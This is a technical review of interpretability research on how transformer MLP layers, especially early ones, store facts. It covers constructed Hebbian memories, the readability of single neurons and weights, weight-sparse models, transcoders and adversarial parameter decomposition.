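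Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a simpler construction for a gated MLP layer. "Hebbian" is the traditional name for memories that add up products of keys and values. Their layer has two input matrices, A and G, filled with random numbers. It multiplies their outputs entry by entry:

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

The output matrix is B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + … + v_Fφ(k_F)ᵀ. With enough neurons, and up to an overall scale, the layer's output for a query q is then approximately:

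(k₁·q)² v₁ + (k₂·q)² v₂ + … + (k_F·q)² v_F

Squaring the dot products reduces how much the wrong values contribute to the output. Suppose the keys and values all have length 1, the values point in random directions, and the query matches one key exactly but has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 1,000 others. The unwanted values then add up to a vector of length about 3.2 without squaring and about 0.32 with it, while the right value has length 1 in both cases.

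No neuron in this layer has a meaning of its own, because its input weights are random and its output weights mix all the facts. A search for sparse neurons or meaningful intermediate states would fail, as it did in Google DeepMind's experiments. Yet three short formulas describe the whole scheme, so the lookup is organised in an understandable way despite having no readable parts. The formulas also let one delete a fact by subtracting its term from B, without changing anything else.

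The paper's title makes a broader claim, supported by a theorem that any gated MLP is a Hebbian memory once one adjusts how it measures similarity. The proof is correct, but it would also apply to a layer that adds numbers. One can use almost any sufficiently large set of inputs as keys and the layer's outputs on them as values, and the adjustment then cancels out and returns the original layer. The theorem offers a way to describe a layer, like the observation that every neuron is a lookup table on a finite dataset, but it isn't evidence that the layer stores facts as separate terms.

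### Imprecise queries

Inside a transformer, an MLP layer rarely receives an exact key. Attention has to pick out the relevant tokens, and it usually lets in a little of the surrounding text. Garcia and colleagues therefore study the margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's score. For randomly spread keys and values, they prove that the smallest margin in their layer is at least:

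1 − C√(F log F / md)

Here m is the number of neurons, d is the width of the input and C is a constant. The margin stays positive only if the number of weights grows in proportion to F log F. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 facts, for example, takes about 2.2 times as many weights.

A barely positive margin is enough for an MLP layer to recall facts from exact keys, but not from imprecise ones. The researchers placed trained MLP layers of different sizes in a small transformer that had to find one key among irrelevant tokens. The layers got every fact right on exact keys as soon as the margin was positive, but the transformer, which gave them imprecise keys, was less accurate until the margin was well above zero.

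Hazy Research estimates that the transformer still retrieves the right fact if the error in the query stays below about √(d/(F log F)). With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, this limit is about a tenth of a key's length, ignoring constants. Adding facts without widening the layer lowers the limit.

Dugan and colleagues had found a related trade-off when they spread the answers further apart before constructing the layer. This reduced the number of parameters by a factor of up to 32 for tightly packed answers, but it made the layer's output more sensitive to small changes in its input, and transformers then had more trouble using it. To test this, the researchers had to remove the residual connections and freeze parts of the attention layer, because the transformer would otherwise memorise the facts elsewhere. A real language model has no such restrictions, so its MLP layers may store facts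 in a less efficient but more robust way, or store them jointly with other layers.

The table compares the constructions on randomly spread keys and values.

| Construction | Proven growth in parameters for F facts | Parameters compared with a trained MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | F log¹² F | more than 100 times |
| Dugan and colleagues | F log F | about 20 times |
| Garcia and colleagues | F log F | 6 to 10 times |

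The last figure is for a version that sets its input weights by least squares instead of at random. Inside a transformer block, it needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP. The proven bounds are only a rough guide to performance. For 10,000 facts, the extra factor of log¹¹ F in the first row is about 40 billion, but the measured differences between the constructions are far smaller.

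### What a matching construction would prove

An understandable construction that stored as many facts as a trained network with the same number of weights would weaken one reason for expecting memorised facts to be unreadable, that an orderly layout would waste too much capacity. Results so far suggest that an understandable procedure loses only a modest amount of capacity, at least for one layer and random facts.

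If a construction's capacity grew at the same rate as that of trained networks, this wouldn't prove that the networks use the same scheme. The constructions above store facts in different ways, as sets of silent neurons, as solutions to a system of equations, and as sums of separate terms, but the capacity of several of them grows at nearly the same rate. If two of these schemes matched trained networks, the match couldn't be evidence for one over the other.

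Predictions about individual weights would be more informative. One could train two networks from the same starting point on lists that differ in a single answer. If the networks worked like the construction by Garcia and colleagues, the input weights would stay the same and the output matrix would change by a single rank-one term. If they worked more like a system of equations, the change would spread through the layer. A reader who experimented with a related kind of layer reported a solution of the second kind, in which adding one fact means adjusting all the others, but didn't publish the details. Training can magnify small differences for unrelated reasons, so the experiment would need many repetitions.

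Being able to change a model's facts is even weaker evidence of understanding, because an MLP layer can be replaced without understanding either the old layer or the new one. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to recall who wrote which books using a fixed MLP layer, then replaced the whole layer with one trained on a revised list. With 10 per cent of the facts changed, the new model scored 0.999 on a standard test of editing, compared with 0.550 for the best method that adjusts existing weights.

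Even a complete account of a small network might not apply to Pythia. The 2026 study trained its networks on every fact at every step, for up to 50,000 steps at a time. Language models' training data presents facts in varied wording and at very different frequencies, and many of those facts imply one another. Garcia and colleagues say their analysis covers constructed MLPs in a single-layer transformer, and leave the layers of pretrained language models to future work.

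## What single neurons and single weights show

Small networks trained on random facts show what a layer could do with its weights. The most direct way to find out what the early layers of a language model actually do is to examine their trained weights, one neuron or one weight at a time. This doesn't require a second network, which might contain structure that the first one lacks. But it makes it easy to miss a feature spread over many neurons.

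### Active neurons and readable neurons

Training can lead to sparse activity, in which few of a layer's neurons are active at once, even when there are no meaningful features to detect. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li and colleagues found that only 3.0 per cent of an MLP layer's neurons were active on an average input in T5-Base, a language model with ReLU layers, and that activity was sparse at every depth. Networks trained on random labels or random inputs also developed sparse activity.

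In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied the OPT family, ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They found early neurons that were interpretable and rarely active. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of the neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on a large and varied set of texts. Many of the others responded to a particular token or a short sequence of tokens, and some then removed information about that token from the residual stream.

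Dead neurons make a layer's computation look sparser than it is. If 70 per cent of a layer's neurons are dead, at most 30 per cent can be active on any input, even if the layer needs all of the live ones. The token detectors are better evidence of readable structure, but a neuron that responds to one token and adds a fixed vector is much like a row of an embedding table, so it fits Google DeepMind's comparison quite well.

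Looking up a name requires combining tokens, and single neurons were harder to interpret for this task. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained probes on Pythia models, limiting each probe to a few neurons. In early layers, the neurons that responded to a compound word such as "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, but a sum over several of these neurons picked out the compound word much better than any single one did. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as the language of the text.

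Even counting active neurons is harder in current models, because most use gated layers. The gate in a SwiGLU neuron multiplies its input t by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with t. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) calls a gate closed when t is zero or below, but a closed gate can still output a nonzero value. The output is −0.27 at t = −1 and 0.73 at t = 1, so a closed gate's output can be over a third as large as an open gate's, with the opposite sign.

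This leakage can matter. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that usually suppresses the word "again". After "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the neuron's gate is slightly closed and the neuron promotes "again" instead. A researcher who treated closed gates as zeros would miss this.

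Ablation gives a better idea of how many neurons a task needs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies a group that makes up 0.2 per cent of the neurons in layer 18 of a Llama model. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The neurons are also readable, because they fall into groups that handle different periodic patterns in numbers. But this is a middle layer performing a rule-based task, and even Google DeepMind's team would expect to find meaningful intermediate states in such a case.

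### What a neuron detects and what it adds

Comparing a neuron's input and output weights can show what kind of operation it performs, even if nobody can say what the weights mean. If their cosine similarity is near 1, the neuron adds more of the direction it detects. If it is near −1, the neuron removes that direction, and if it is near 0, the neuron writes something new. A neuron that detects "Michael Jordan" and adds "plays basketball" might have a cosine near 0, while one that only strengthens "plays basketball" should have a high cosine.

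Gerstner and Schütze classified all the MLP neurons of 12 gated models in this way, with a cut-off of 0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25 per cent of neurons wrote along a direction they also detected, and the share rose to 50 per cent in layers 7 to 11. Most of these neurons strengthened what they detected when a separate condition at the gate was met. In the last few layers, the typical neuron tended slightly towards removing what it detected.

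Layers 7 to 11 are 25 to 40 per cent of the way through this model, later than the layers that look up athletes in Pythia. The first layer varied considerably from model to model. Gerstner and Schütze also chose neurons from the last layers for their detailed case studies, and warn that their interpretations may not apply to earlier layers.

The 0.5 cut-off leaves out many neurons whose weights are clearly related. Two random vectors in 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance. Pythia's baseball neuron, at 0.456, would fall just short of the cut-off. *Closed Gates Leak* instead divides neurons by the sign of a weighted dot product, so it includes the weakly aligned ones.

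A moderate cosine also doesn't distinguish amplification from lookup. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" may look like an amplifying neuron, because the model represents the two concepts with similar vectors. They suggest that such neurons add related facts to an entity's representation, but they hadn't yet tested this by ablation.

In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in models without gates. They trained models with 29 million to 405 million parameters and measured whether each neuron's output pointed with or against the direction that activated it. In the largest model, 83.2 per cent of neurons pointed against it, compared with half before training. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, the share was 98.5 per cent. The opposition was weak near the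 input and strongest around the middle of the network.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measure direction. Gerstner and Schütze compare the weights alone. Oh and colleagues take the direction that would most increase a neuron's activation and average it over real inputs. If a gated neuron is usually closed, its gate contributes a negative factor, which reverses that direction. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, a gated model, the weights alone suggest amplification, but the measure based on real inputs does not.

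Training clearly produces the pairing of input and output weights. Oh and colleagues shuffled the output weights among each layer's neurons 999 times, and no shuffle made the layer's response to small input changes as symmetric as the trained pairing did. When they trained on the same tokens in random order, some pairing remained, but the output weights didn't come to oppose their paired input weights. So the opposition depends on the order of natural text, but pairing alone is not evidence that a layer has learned anything about language beyond how common each token is.

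They also shuffled the output weights partway through training. As training continued, each neuron's output weights turned back towards the ones it had before the shuffle. When the shuffle came early enough, the loss recovered completely, even though the new output weights reached a cosine of only about 0.5 with the originals. Different sets of output weights can therefore give the same loss. This is structure in the weights, including those of early layers, but it is a general pattern that doesn't explain how the model distinguishes Michael Jordan from Michael Smith.

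### Rotating weights towards words

Neurons that look unreadable might be mixtures of readable parts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate these parts using only the weights. Their method, ROTATE, starts by multiplying a neuron's weight vector by the matrix the model uses to score next tokens, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vector represents one concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to zero.

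Kurtosis measures how far a set of numbers has this shape. In the version that ROTATE uses, a normal distribution has kurtosis 0. If 10 of 1,000 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 95. The method rotates the neuron's vector w to find a nearby vector v that minimises:

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favours vectors that single out a few tokens, the second keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance. ROTATE then hides the tokens it has found and repeats the search, 50 times for each weight vector. The resulting vectors are called vocabulary channels. In a sample from Gemma-2-2B, 97.1 per cent of the channels' top tokens ranked outside the original neuron's top 200.

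Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of a neuron's gate by having a language model describe each channel in words. They then prompted for texts that fit the description and texts that didn't. A channel passed if the texts that fit activated the neuron significantly more than those that didn't. In another test, they gave a language model one of the neuron's strongest activations and had it choose the right channel's description from five options.

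| Model and layer | Channels that passed | Activations matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 2 | 46.9% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 45.7% | 55.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 8 | 45.2% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 46.1% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 42.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 4 | 49.7% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 49.3% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 70.9% | 55.1% |
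| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 57.5% | 49.3% |
| Random baseline | 20–25% | 20% |

Early layers thus have some readable structure in their gate weights. Avrahamy and colleagues report the strongest results in middle-to-late layers. This is true of Llama, but in Gemma the share of channels that passed hardly changes with depth and is slightly higher at layer 2 than anywhere else. This is evidence against a sharp divide in readability between early and later weights.

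The comparison between models is somewhat biased against early layers. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so token scores are meaningful near its input. Llama uses separate matrices, and its early layers may represent words in directions that the output matrix doesn't detect. A search of OLMo-2-7B's weights found the highest kurtosis in layers 15 to 20 and the last few layers, but this kurtosis also measures alignment with the output vocabulary.

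A channel can pass these tests without explaining much, because the texts that fit its description only have to activate the neuron more on average, and the matching test uses only the neuron's strongest activations. The method also produces 50 channels for each of a neuron's three weight vectors, which comes to nearly 1.4 million channels in one Gemma layer of 9,216 neurons. Even if all of them were readable, together they would be closer to a table than to a short rule.

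ROTATE also finds only features that align with words. In the 405-million-parameter model trained by Oh and colleagues, only about one neuron in twelve substantially changed the next-token scores, and five in six of these were in the last quarter of the network. About seven in ten of all neurons mainly affected later layers. A neuron that helps represent "Michael Jordan" so that a later layer can retrieve facts about him may have no obvious set of output tokens, and ROTATE would then find no structure in it.

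### A readable last layer

The most detailed analysis of single neurons in a whole MLP layer covers GPT-2 Small's last layer, not an early one. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) labels 27 of that layer's 3,072 neurons. Seven of them are active in ordinary, predictable contexts. On average, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token when up to four of the seven are active and lowers it when five or more are. The other 20 neurons promote common function words, suppress wrong candidates or detect boundaries such as the start of a paragraph.

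The named neurons leave most of the layer unexplained. Setting all 20 in the second group to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.1 per cent. Balogh describes the remaining neurons (about 3,040) as holding knowledge that nobody can read one neuron at a time.

Balogh also searched the other 11 layers for similar groups, comparing pairs of neurons by the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. The highest value in layers 0 to 3 was between 0.06 and 0.16, and the highest in any layer before the last was 0.384. In the last layer, the most closely matched pair of named neurons had a value of 0.998.

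Balogh's automatic procedure found no readable routing in the early layers of GPT-2 Small, but this does not show that none exists there. When Balogh applied the procedure to the last layer, it found a maximum of only 0.123 and missed the group already known to be there, so it could have missed similar groups in early layers too.

Evidence from larger models is also thin. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reports a far weaker version of the pattern in GPT-2 Large, but it looked at neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron numbering is arbitrary, so this comparison was unlikely to find equivalent neurons even if they exist.

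### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a model so that its individual weights are easier to read. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training. In one of their models, trained on Python code, about 99 per cent of the weights are zero. A neuron in such a model has only a few inputs, and researchers can trace small circuits by hand, such as the one that closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it.

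Weight sparsity is different from sparse activity. A neuron with dense weights may be active on only one token in a thousand and still depend on every dimension of the residual stream, while a neuron in a weight-sparse model may be active on most tokens but depend on only nine dimensions.

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether each remaining weight has a role that someone can describe. They tested MLP weights in four models. One was the Python model and another was Pythia-70m, a small dense relative of the model that looks up athletes. The other two came from Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), which trained a sparse and a dense model of the same architecture on simple stories. The test works as follows:

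1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where this changes the model's predictions most.
2. Show these places to a language model, with eight tokens of context on each side, and ask it to write a rule for when the weight matters. The rule is a short Python function that returns true or false at each token. Collect 100 candidates.
3. Restore the weight only where the rule is true, then only where it is false, and measure how much of the damage each repairs.
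4. Keep the best rule and test it on text that the language model hasn't seen.

Suppose the model's loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3410 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule is false lowers the loss to 2.3408, the opposite rule recovers 20 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the rule is true for no more than half of the tokens. The limit on tokens excludes the rule "always", which would get a perfect score for every weight.

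| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of non-zero weights. For the robust rate, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each rule on ten further samples of text and required its average score to be reliably high. Nearly all the apparent successes in the dense models failed this test. In Pythia-70m, about half the variation in scores between weights was due to the choice of text, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in the sparse models.

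The two stories models give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. In this pair, sparse training made a non-zero weight about six times as likely to pass. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but never changed the order of the four models.

The rates combine weights from all MLP layers, so they don't show whether early layers are easier or harder to read. The first layer of the Python model does contain some readable examples, including one neuron for double quotes and another for single quotes. One input weight of the single-quote neuron scored 0.98, but another scored only 0.34, so even a neuron with a clear role can have inputs that are hard to describe.

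### What counts as a readable weight

A rule can pass without expressing a concept. Many of the rules test whether the current token is in a short list, such as "th", "ode" and "b". Such a rule may accurately predict when a weight matters, but it is a small lookup table. Other weights have clearer roles. In the Python model, a neuron that detects numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and their rules include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

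The test can also fail weights that do have a clear role. For one weight in the circuit for closing quotation marks, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the rule could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the score rose to 0.83. A weight that matters for athletes would be even harder to describe, since a Python function that checks nearby tokens can't easily check whether a name belongs to an athlete.

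Weights in dense models are also harder to test because each has less effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the robust test. The dense stories model had few weights with effects that large, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none. Some dense weights may fail because their effects are too small to measure reliably, even if they contribute to something interpretable.

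Dense models pose a further difficulty because each input weight connects a neuron to only one coordinate of the residual stream, and the stream has no preferred axes. Suppose a neuron responds to a feature that lies along the first of two coordinates, with weights (1, 0). Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes the weights to about (0.71, 0.71), and neither can be interpreted alone. Sparse training largely fixes the axes, because a rotation would make the zero weights nonzero.

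The low rates for dense models are thus good evidence that most of their raw weights can't be understood one at a time, but much weaker evidence that the layers lack structure. The hand-built memory of Garcia and colleagues, for example, would almost certainly fail this test despite its simple design.

The sparse models show that training can produce readable weights, but not that ordinary models already contain them in a hidden form. They were trained on Python code and simple stories, which require few facts about named people. Storing many such facts takes many weights, so a model with 99 per cent of its weights at zero would probably have to give up many of the facts or be much larger.

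## Decomposing early layers into learned components

Neurons and raw weights are only one way to divide up a layer. A pattern across 500 neurons might detect "Michael" even if no single neuron does. Researchers look for such patterns in two ways. They can train a transcoder to stand in for the layer and study the transcoder, or they can split the layer's own weight matrices into simpler pieces.

### Fitting a substitute

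A transcoder has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, with features in place of neurons. It differs in being wider and in having a penalty for using many features at once. If feature i has activation aᵢ and output vector dᵢ, training minimises:

|MLP(x) − T(x)|² + λ(a₁|d₁| + a₂|d₂| + …)

The first term makes the transcoder's output T(x) match the layer's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to a layer with 1,024 neurons.

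A good fit shows that the layer's outputs have a sparse description, which is much weaker than showing that its weights have structure. Suppose an early layer stored 1,500 names in no order at all. A transcoder with 1,500 features, each detecting one name and adding that name's vector, would reproduce the layer on those names with one active feature at a time. Each feature would be readable, but together they would only list the layer's outputs. Google DeepMind's team expected a wide sparse autoencoder to find an "is Michael Jordan" feature in Pythia, so a successful transcoder on early layers would not contradict the team's guess.

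Transcoders can also introduce structure of their own. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders of different sizes on one small language model. The number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57 per cent of them had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. The larger one had apparently split broad features into narrower ones, so the number of features depends at least as much on the size the experimenter chose as on the layer.

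They also replaced all four of the model's MLP layers at once. Among transcoders trained on the original model's activations, the best raised the model's loss by only 0.18 when given those activations. When each of these transcoders instead received inputs containing the errors of the earlier ones, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on inputs with errors raised the loss by about 1.6 to 2.2 when given the original activations. A faithful copy of each layer should do about equally well on both kinds of input, so these transcoders had partly learned to compensate for the conditions of their training.

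### Features in a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues studied a single-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, so its features may reflect the work of late layers as well as early ones. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text and promotes the bytes that Chinese characters start with. Another responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. A third is strongly active only on newlines, and its 50 strongest activations were all in repeated declarations in computer code.

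Turner and colleagues worked out how the newline feature recognises its context. They used virtual weights, which are products of the model's matrices that give the direct effect of one unit on another. For example, multiplying a token's embedding by a feature's input weights gives the token's direct effect on that feature. The newline feature's largest positive virtual weights came from positions in the text, such as 10th or 500th, but position also affects the feature through attention, which almost cancels the direct effect.

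The important weights were negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. Attention gives the feature similar input on newlines and on other whitespace in code, and the negative weights keep it inactive on everything except newlines. The feature therefore combines the current token with its context, which a table with one row per token could not do. The mechanism is readable, but the model is very small and the feature belongs to the transcoder rather than to the MLP itself.

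### Weights that do nothing useful

The newline feature also shows why large weights can be misleading. This model's residual stream has to connect thousands of tokens and features through 256 dimensions, so their directions overlap. Two units that never need to interact can have a large virtual weight between them by accident. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

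Their clearest example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

The researchers scored each virtual weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises without it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

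effectiveness = ½ × average over text of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists the amount the weight adds to each token's score, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p. If a weight adds 2 to the score of a single token with probability 0.01, its effectiveness at that position is about 0.02. If the token's probability is one in a million, the effectiveness is about 0.000002. This is why the large weight from "IN" to "utions" has so little effect.

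Writing out all the virtual weights expands the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15 per cent is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the model's parameter count. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were helpful on average, so a better way of scoring them probably wouldn't make the model much sparser. But the researchers estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, though removing all the others together could do more damage than this suggests.

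So the computation stayed dense even after the researchers described it in terms of tokens and mostly readable features. This somewhat supports Google DeepMind's pessimism, but the result covers attention as well as the MLP layer, and only one choice of basis. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better basis exists, for example one that describes tokens by language or part of speech.

### Splitting the weights themselves

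Parameter decomposition avoids the substitute. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, called adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It measures how far the input points along v and adds that much of u to the output. In an MLP layer's first matrix, v is a direction in the residual stream and u is a pattern across all the neurons, so a subcomponent can represent something that no single neuron does. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix.

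There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. The method looks for one in which the model needs few of the terms at any position in a text:

1. A second network examines the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g at each position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that removing any part of it should leave the output unchanged.
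2. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask equals r and can take any value from 0 to 1.
3. The method chooses r at random in one run. In another, it chooses r by gradient ascent to change the model's output as much as possible.
4. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the second network so that the output stays close to the original model's in both runs, with as little causal importance as possible.

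The full loss has five terms:

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_random + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_Δ

The first two terms measure how far the masked model's predictions are from the original's. The last term keeps the remainder small. L_importance is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to this sum when p is 2 but about 0.16 when p is 0.4, so training eventually pushes small importances to zero.

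L_frequency discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. If s is the total of a subcomponent's gᵖ over a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). One subcomponent necessary at eight positions adds about 25.4 units, while two that are each necessary at four positions add about 18.6 together. Training therefore tends to split a subcomponent in two if it does two separate jobs.

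### Why the removals are adversarial

Suppose one subcomponent raises the score for "basketball" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together could miss both. The adversary would find that removing only one changes the answer, so the method would have to count both as important.

The same requirement excludes a decomposition that is only a lookup table of the training data. Such a decomposition would have a separate set of weights for each text, adjusted to reproduce the model's output on that text and labeled unimportant on all others. It would fit the training data perfectly without revealing anything about the model, but it would fail when the adversary switched on the weights for other texts. The method can still find a lookup table that the model itself contains, provided the table's entries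 do not interfere with one another.

However, requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused parts each contribute a little noise that mostly cancels. If 1,000 such parts each contribute 0.01 with a random sign, the total is typically about 0.3. An adversary that kept only the positive contributions could raise it to about 5. The final evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same choices across a whole batch of texts, so it can't fit them to the noise in one text.

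### The first layer of a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on text from the Pile. They decomposed the six weight matrices in each layer, two in the MLP and four in attention, but not the embedding matrix. Every layer started with 9,728 subcomponents. In the table, a subcomponent is counted as live if its average causal importance is above one millionth, and as used at a position if its importance there is above zero.

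| Layer | Live subcomponents | Used per position | Share of live ones used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, nearly 14 times the number of live subcomponents in layer 0, and the layer uses about 45 subcomponents at once. This suggests that tokens share subcomponents, and that the layer combines them to produce its output for each token. If the layer stored a separate entry for each token, one would expect at least one subcomponent per token, with only a few in use at a time.

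The comparison with the vocabulary is less informative than it looks, because layer 0 started with too few subcomponents to give every token its own. That limit probably didn't determine the result, since about 6,000 subcomponents went unused and quadrupling the starting number in all layers left the total number of live ones almost unchanged. But each of the six matrices has a rank of at most 768, so they can always be written exactly using 4,608 rank-one matrices in total, even if the layer had learned an unrelated output for every token. The method can find more than 4,608 subcomponents when parts are in superposition, but a count below 4,608 is not surprising in itself.

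The figure of 44.6 is more informative, because a standard linear-algebra decomposition would generally need nearly all of its 4,608 pieces at every position, and there is no guarantee that the weights can be written as a sum in which the model needs only 1 per cent as many. Google DeepMind's team guessed that early layers lacked this kind of sparsity, although it was measured here in a different model and on ordinary text instead of athletes' names.

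The figures for layer 0 cover attention as well as the MLP. Attention started with 3,072 of the layer's 9,728 subcomponents. Even if all of those stayed live, the MLP would have 637 of the 3,709 live subcomponents, and it probably has more. The 44.6 could be divided between attention and the MLP in almost any way.

### What the first MLP layer responds to

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her". One subcomponent in the first MLP layer's input matrix responds to the embedding of "princess". It activates another in the output matrix that responds to women's names and other words about women. Attention in layer 3 then carries this information to the word "lost", where it promotes "her". When the researchers removed the subcomponent that writes the result in layer 3, the model's top prediction became "his".

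The corresponding subcomponents for "prince" respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six main subcomponents from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". The model therefore seems to predict "his" unless something marks the person as female.

Other subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to verbs such as "lost", and these help the model predict that a pronoun will follow. Three more respond to an opening angle bracket and help the model close it later.

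"Female" is a property many words share, and it is distinct from both the input "princess" and the answer "her". It is therefore a meaningful intermediate representation in the sense of the December 2023 claim, and what *Fact Finding* calls a macrofeature. But it is also a property of a single token, so the model's embedding table may already contain it, in which case the MLP layer might only be passing it on or strengthening it. The subcomponent is also not entirely specific to "female", because it responds in other contexts, particularly scientific ones.

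None of these examples requires the layer to combine tokens into a name. The closest is an attention subcomponent in layer 1, which an automatic procedure labels as responding to continuations of multi-token entities and compound words. It could be part of detokenization, but it helps bring the pieces of a name together and doesn't retrieve facts about the person.

### How much the decomposition leaves out

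The original model's loss is 2.71. With every subcomponent fully active and the remainder left out, it is 2.72, so the subcomponents add up to nearly the whole model. The loss rises to 2.84 with random masks, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the subcomponents that the method marks as important. At 3.02, the typical probability of the correct next token is about a quarter lower than in the original model.

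The damage can also be expressed as the share of its training compute that the original model needed to reach the same loss. This share is 27 per cent with random masks and 8 to 12 per cent when only the important parts are kept. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the share was only 10 per cent when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the two models may have been trained with different efficiency, but it shows that this loss of performance isn't unusual.

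The decomposition is less robust to the adversary. The table shows how far the predictions moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence (0 means identical predictions).

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Within 160 steps, the adversary can destroy the model's predictions by removing only parts that the method labels unimportant. Some of this damage may come from the adversary exploiting noise, but the researchers think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

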